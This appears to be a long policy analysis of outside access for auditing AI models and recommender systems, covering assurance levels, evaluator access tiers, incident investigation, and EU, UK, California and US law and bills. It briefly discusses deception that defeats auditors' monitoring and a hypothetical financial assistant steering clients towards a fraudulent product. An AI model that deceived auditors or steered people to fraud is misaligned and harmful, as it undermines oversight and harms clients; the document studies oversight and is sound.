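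Suppose the presumption is that the recommender follows viewers' tastes, and the charge is that it shapes them. If both explanations predict the same recommendations for every test account, the test will reject the presumption 5% of the time whether it is true or false, no matter how many queries the regulator makes. The regulator needs evidence of how viewers respond, because that would differ between the two explanations. Cen and Alur's test is therefore a good argument for access to the deployment environment, although they propose it for deciding on access to the system.

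### Frameworks for auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for companies whose models are at or near the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies. The costs are their rough estimates.

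| Level | Main access | Duration | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some internal signals, samples of training logs and data, and interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
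| AAL-3 | Weights, training data and authority to examine any decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring |
| AAL-4 | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

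Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still be wrong about the company's overall risk. The auditor may have examined the best-behaved of several models. The company may also have changed a prompt, filter or tool since the audit without changing the model. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors therefore check that the model they examined is the one in use, and at AAL-3 they continuously monitor its behaviour in deployment.

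The framework therefore lets auditors observe a deployed system, but it does not list experiments on users as a method at any level. Auditors can test a system with simulated traffic in a secure environment, but that can't replace evidence about real users. Omitting user experiments is significant because the framework's scope includes social harms such as addiction to AI. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out serious deception by the company and still not know whether its product made people use it compulsively. An AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine any decision would help, since it should cover the experiments behind the company's launch decisions.

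Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, address a narrower problem. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match each to a phrase in the Code:

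- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model ("best practice"). It might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information ("the state of the art"). It might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information ("more innovative processes"). It might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

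A company could therefore claim to follow "best practice" while offering the lowest of the three levels. The time evaluators get with a model also varies, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator can establish that a model can write working code for a cyberattack without observing real users, so under the framework the company describes the deployment to the evaluator. An auditor who used the framework to examine a recommender's objective could get AL3 access and still have no evidence about viewers.

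Charnock and colleagues also describe a standard called AEF-1, which requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. That wording is vague, but it is a better starting point for an audit of objectives because it makes the required access depend on the claim.

### Investigating after an incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process for investigating incidents in which the investigator first lists the evidence they can reach. The investigator then collects whatever will disappear soonest, preserves it with a record of who handled it, analyses it, and reports each finding with a level of confidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the investigator asks the provider for more or records the gap in the report.

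Their order of collection starts with the contents of a chip's memory, which can vanish between requests, then moves to the full prompt, logs and documents that the system used, and ends with the weights and training data. The evidence that disappears fastest usually survives only if someone set up logging beforehand. The weights and training data often explain the most but usually stay with the developer, so people who discover harm tend to have the least access to its cause.

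In the hypothetical case of the financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product, the regulator preserves transcripts and version numbers, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that investigators need a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Proofs like FlashProve's could provide part of this link.

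The process provides for records from the deployment environment and replays of the components an investigator can reach. It doesn't provide for new tests on users, since it starts after the harm has occurred. The paper describes it as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

Experts disagree about how much access regulators usually have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists their access as grey-box or white-box, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator. Both could be right, because a regulator may have strong legal powers but hold only a few harmful outputs when an investigation starts, and how soon it gets further access depends on the law.

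### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

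The article doesn't mention weights, but a model's source code is of little use without them, so "further appropriate technical means" could reasonably include them. The article's larger limitation for auditing objectives is that it covers evaluations of the model, not experiments on its users. It also wouldn't help the regulator with the video recommender, because that is not a general-purpose model.

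Under the Code of Practice, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safety measures, and promise not to retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

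For high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools, Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs that make it possible to trace how the system functioned. Article 74 gives authorities full access to documentation and training data. They can get source code only if it is necessary and tests based on the documentation and data have failed to settle whether the system complies. This rule resembles Cen and Alur's approach, in which an auditor gets deeper access after showing that simpler evidence is insufficient.

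### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is more useful for auditing a recommender. Under Article 37, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises", and answer the auditor's questions. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, audit tests include measurements, experiments and checks of algorithms. The auditor assesses whether the platform complies with the Act, so a platform could pass without anyone establishing what its recommender has learned to pursue.

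Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators demand the data they need to monitor compliance. Platforms must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data to study systemic risks such as harm to mental health. The Commission's rules for these requests, adopted in July 2025, give A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product.

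The Commission has stronger powers. During an inspection under Article 69, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and require staff to explain algorithms. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms at any time to monitor compliance, require the company to preserve documents and appoint outside experts. "Algorithms" could well include the weights, because nobody can predict what a modern recommender will show without them.

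With these powers, the regulator in the invented case could get the logs, the training code, the launch decisions and the results of past experiments, and probably run the recommender on invented histories. None of these articles expressly lets the Commission order a new experiment on users. A company might agree to one under Article 71, which allows it to offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. If the company had never tested a varied feed and refused to test one, the regulator would be left with logs and assumptions about viewers.

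### The UK's power to require a test

The UK's Online Safety Act comes closest to giving a regulator the right to require a test. Section 100 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a company to generate information that doesn't yet exist. Ofcom can also require remote access to watch a service's algorithms operate in real time, or to see the results of a test or demonstration as the company performs it. Other sections let Ofcom interview staff, enter premises and commission a report from an outside expert. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

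Ofcom could therefore specify a thousand viewing histories, have the company run its recommender on them and watch the results. This would be good evidence of what the recommender does, and the company could not choose the examples. But it would not show how people respond to the recommendations. Section 100 doesn't expressly mention changing what ordinary users see, so a company might well challenge an order to run a randomised trial on its users.

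An order under this power would be less contentious if it had the company generate information from tests it has already run, because nobody would have to see a new feed. If the company once randomly assigned viewers to more or less varied feeds, Ofcom could ask it to calculate how their viewing differed six months later.

AISI, in contrast, has no statutory power to demand a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its December report on monitoring. However good the tests are, this access is a poor basis for regular oversight because a company can grant, withhold and restore it.

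### Attempts to examine ranking algorithms

Data from a deployment environment can add a lot of evidence to an investigation, as it did in the European Commission's competition case against Google. The Commission investigated whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service over rival services in its search results. According to its press release of 27 June 2017, the Commission obtained company documents and 5.2 terabytes of actual search results from about 1.7 billion queries. It also used experiments and surveys on how a result's position affects clicks.

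The Commission had evidence that Google's ranking affected how much traffic its rivals received. On a desktop computer, the first search result received about 35% of clicks, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. Relevance alone might explain that gap, since Google presumably puts the most relevant results first, but moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half.

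The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion after investigating for almost seven years, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The Commission relied on how Google treated its own service and what effect this had. These are easier to establish than the goal Google's ranking system had learned, which the Commission never had to prove.

The Commission has also sought evidence about X's recommender under the Digital Services Act. On 17 January 2025, it requested internal documents on the recommender and any recent changes, and ordered X to preserve documents on future changes until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs so that it could examine directly how content spread. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and failing to give researchers access to public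 data. The investigation of the recommender continued, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, its AI model.

X announced in July 2025 that French criminal investigators had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts, and that it had refused. Prosecutors searched its Paris offices in February 2026. A search can secure documents and computers, but investigators would still need records of users' behaviour to find out how the algorithm affected them.

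The Google case took longer but produced better evidence on effects, mainly because the Commission had experiments as well as records. In a slow investigation, the company may also replace its ranking system before investigators understand it, as X's change of recommender shows. An order to preserve documents helps only if the company also keeps the old weights and enough data to run them.

### California

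SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish staff who warn of catastrophic dangers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

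The law gives no outsider a right to query a model before release, inspect its weights or read its logs. A company can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Someone auditing a model's objective would mainly gain documents about what the company intended and incident reports that show where to look.

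*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has also passed SB 813, a measure to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could give the public better reason to trust an auditor, but it wouldn't show what the auditor had been able to examine.

### Proposals in the US Congress

In July 2026, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits and incident reports. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for mandatory outside reviews. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined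 the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act's three sponsors had announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The table also includes a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published (The Next Web, October 2026). None of the four was law in early December.

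| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would test models | When the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Put forward by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by refusing approval |
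| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the danger seems unacceptable |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision after criticism | Evaluators who would need no licence | If it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the deepest access, because its evaluators would work for the government and a company could not simply end the arrangement. That would answer SE Gyges's main objection to METR's work at Anthropic. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The evaluators would also test models before the company used or released them, so the tests could not show how a product changes the people who use it.

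The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up the system of evaluations, so much would depend on the rules it wrote after a bill passed. A requirement to keep randomised experiments and successive versions of a model's weights would help auditors of objectives. Keeping them would also cost much less than trying to recreate them after an incident.

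The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force", a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic had already signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can hire an auditor by the deadline and still not give it enough access to reach a useful conclusion.

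### What the laws in force provide

The table compares what an outsider can get under the laws in force and the Code of Practice. "Not named" means the text doesn't mention that kind of access, although a broader phrase might cover it.

| Instrument | Records | Queries | Weights | Staff and documents | Tests in the deployment environment | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Information on request | Yes | Not named | Documents on request | No | The Commission |
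| EU Code of Practice | Not named | Yes | Only at the deepest level of access | Information about the model | No | Evaluators, for tests after release |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (annual audit) | All relevant data | Yes, as audit tests | Not named | Premises, documents and answers from the company | Checks of algorithms, but no express right to change users' feeds | The company, which can remove confidential details |
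| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (vetted researchers) | Yes, if needed to study systemic risks | Not named | Not named | Some internal data | Results of the company's past experiments | Researchers, who must make their results public |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 (Commission) | Yes | Not named | Perhaps, as "algorithms" | Yes | No express right to order new ones | The Commission |
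| Online Safety Act | Yes | Yes, through tests that the company performs | Not named | Yes | Live observation, but no express right to change users' feeds | Ofcom |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports | No | No | Published documents and protection for whistleblowers | No | The company, with redactions |

Privacy and trade-secret rules limit what the Commission, Ofcom and researchers can publish. The researchers' right under Article 40 is probably the strongest option in the last two columns for an audit of objectives. Researchers can request the results of past experiments and must publish what they find, though they can't order new experiments.

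### Trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information. Anthropic considers some of it commercially sensitive, such as its use of computing power and its training methods. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out a model's size and details of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

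The objection is a particular problem for an audit of objectives, because the formula a company uses to reward its model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of the training objective. But the objection is a stronger argument against publishing the formula than against showing it to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" examines confidential material and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

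An auditor can also work on the company's premises, use an account that expires, and run analyses on weights that nobody can copy. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or create serious security risks, but the platform must then propose another way to provide suitable data. Under a similar rule for auditors, a company that objected to a request would have to propose a safer way to share the evidence.

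### Privacy and security

Viewing histories and private conversations can reveal a person's health, politics or state of mind. Cen and Alur note that EU regulators must follow strict principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data. An auditor would find it hard to justify asking for everyone's complete history if a random sample would be enough.

The most useful evidence about whether a feed changes viewers' tastes can also be among the least intrusive. If a company randomly gave 50,000 viewers a varied feed and compared them with 50,000 others, the auditor could start with each group's average outcomes and their margins of error. The company could calculate these on its own servers, and the auditor could check the calculation on a small protected sample. A year of ordinary logs would be weaker evidence of the feed's effect on viewers, even though it would expose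 far more about each of them.

Weights pose greater security risks than logs. A thief could run stolen weights without the company's safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Secure hardware might let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the test. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this with a system called PySyft, but only on small models that no customer used.

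Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them a dedicated contact and using standard terms, so that companies don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch. Staff time seems a weak reason for companies that spend billions on computing to refuse access, though it might justify a lighter audit for a small developer.

### The fight over publication

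In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. A person familiar with past dealings said that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

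*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

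Anthropic's distinction is practical because a new evaluator may not know which details are sensitive. But a company that can approve reports can also delay or block one that would damage it, and new evaluators have the least reputation to lose by yielding to the company. A fixed list of what the company may remove, like the one in METR's terms at Anthropic, would protect secrets without giving the company control over the conclusions.

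Reuters also describes two measures under discussion to prevent leaks. Company staff would watch embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Watching evaluators conflicts with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want secure environments that prevent a company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests. If staff see which questions an auditor asks, the company can prepare its next model for them. Restricting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder to compare companies, and there are few qualified evaluators to share between them.

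A company with a veto over publication could hide that an auditor lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. If the company with the video recommender refused to share its past experiments, the auditor could then, without revealing any trade secret, report the refusal and decline to confirm that the feed does not change viewers' tastes.
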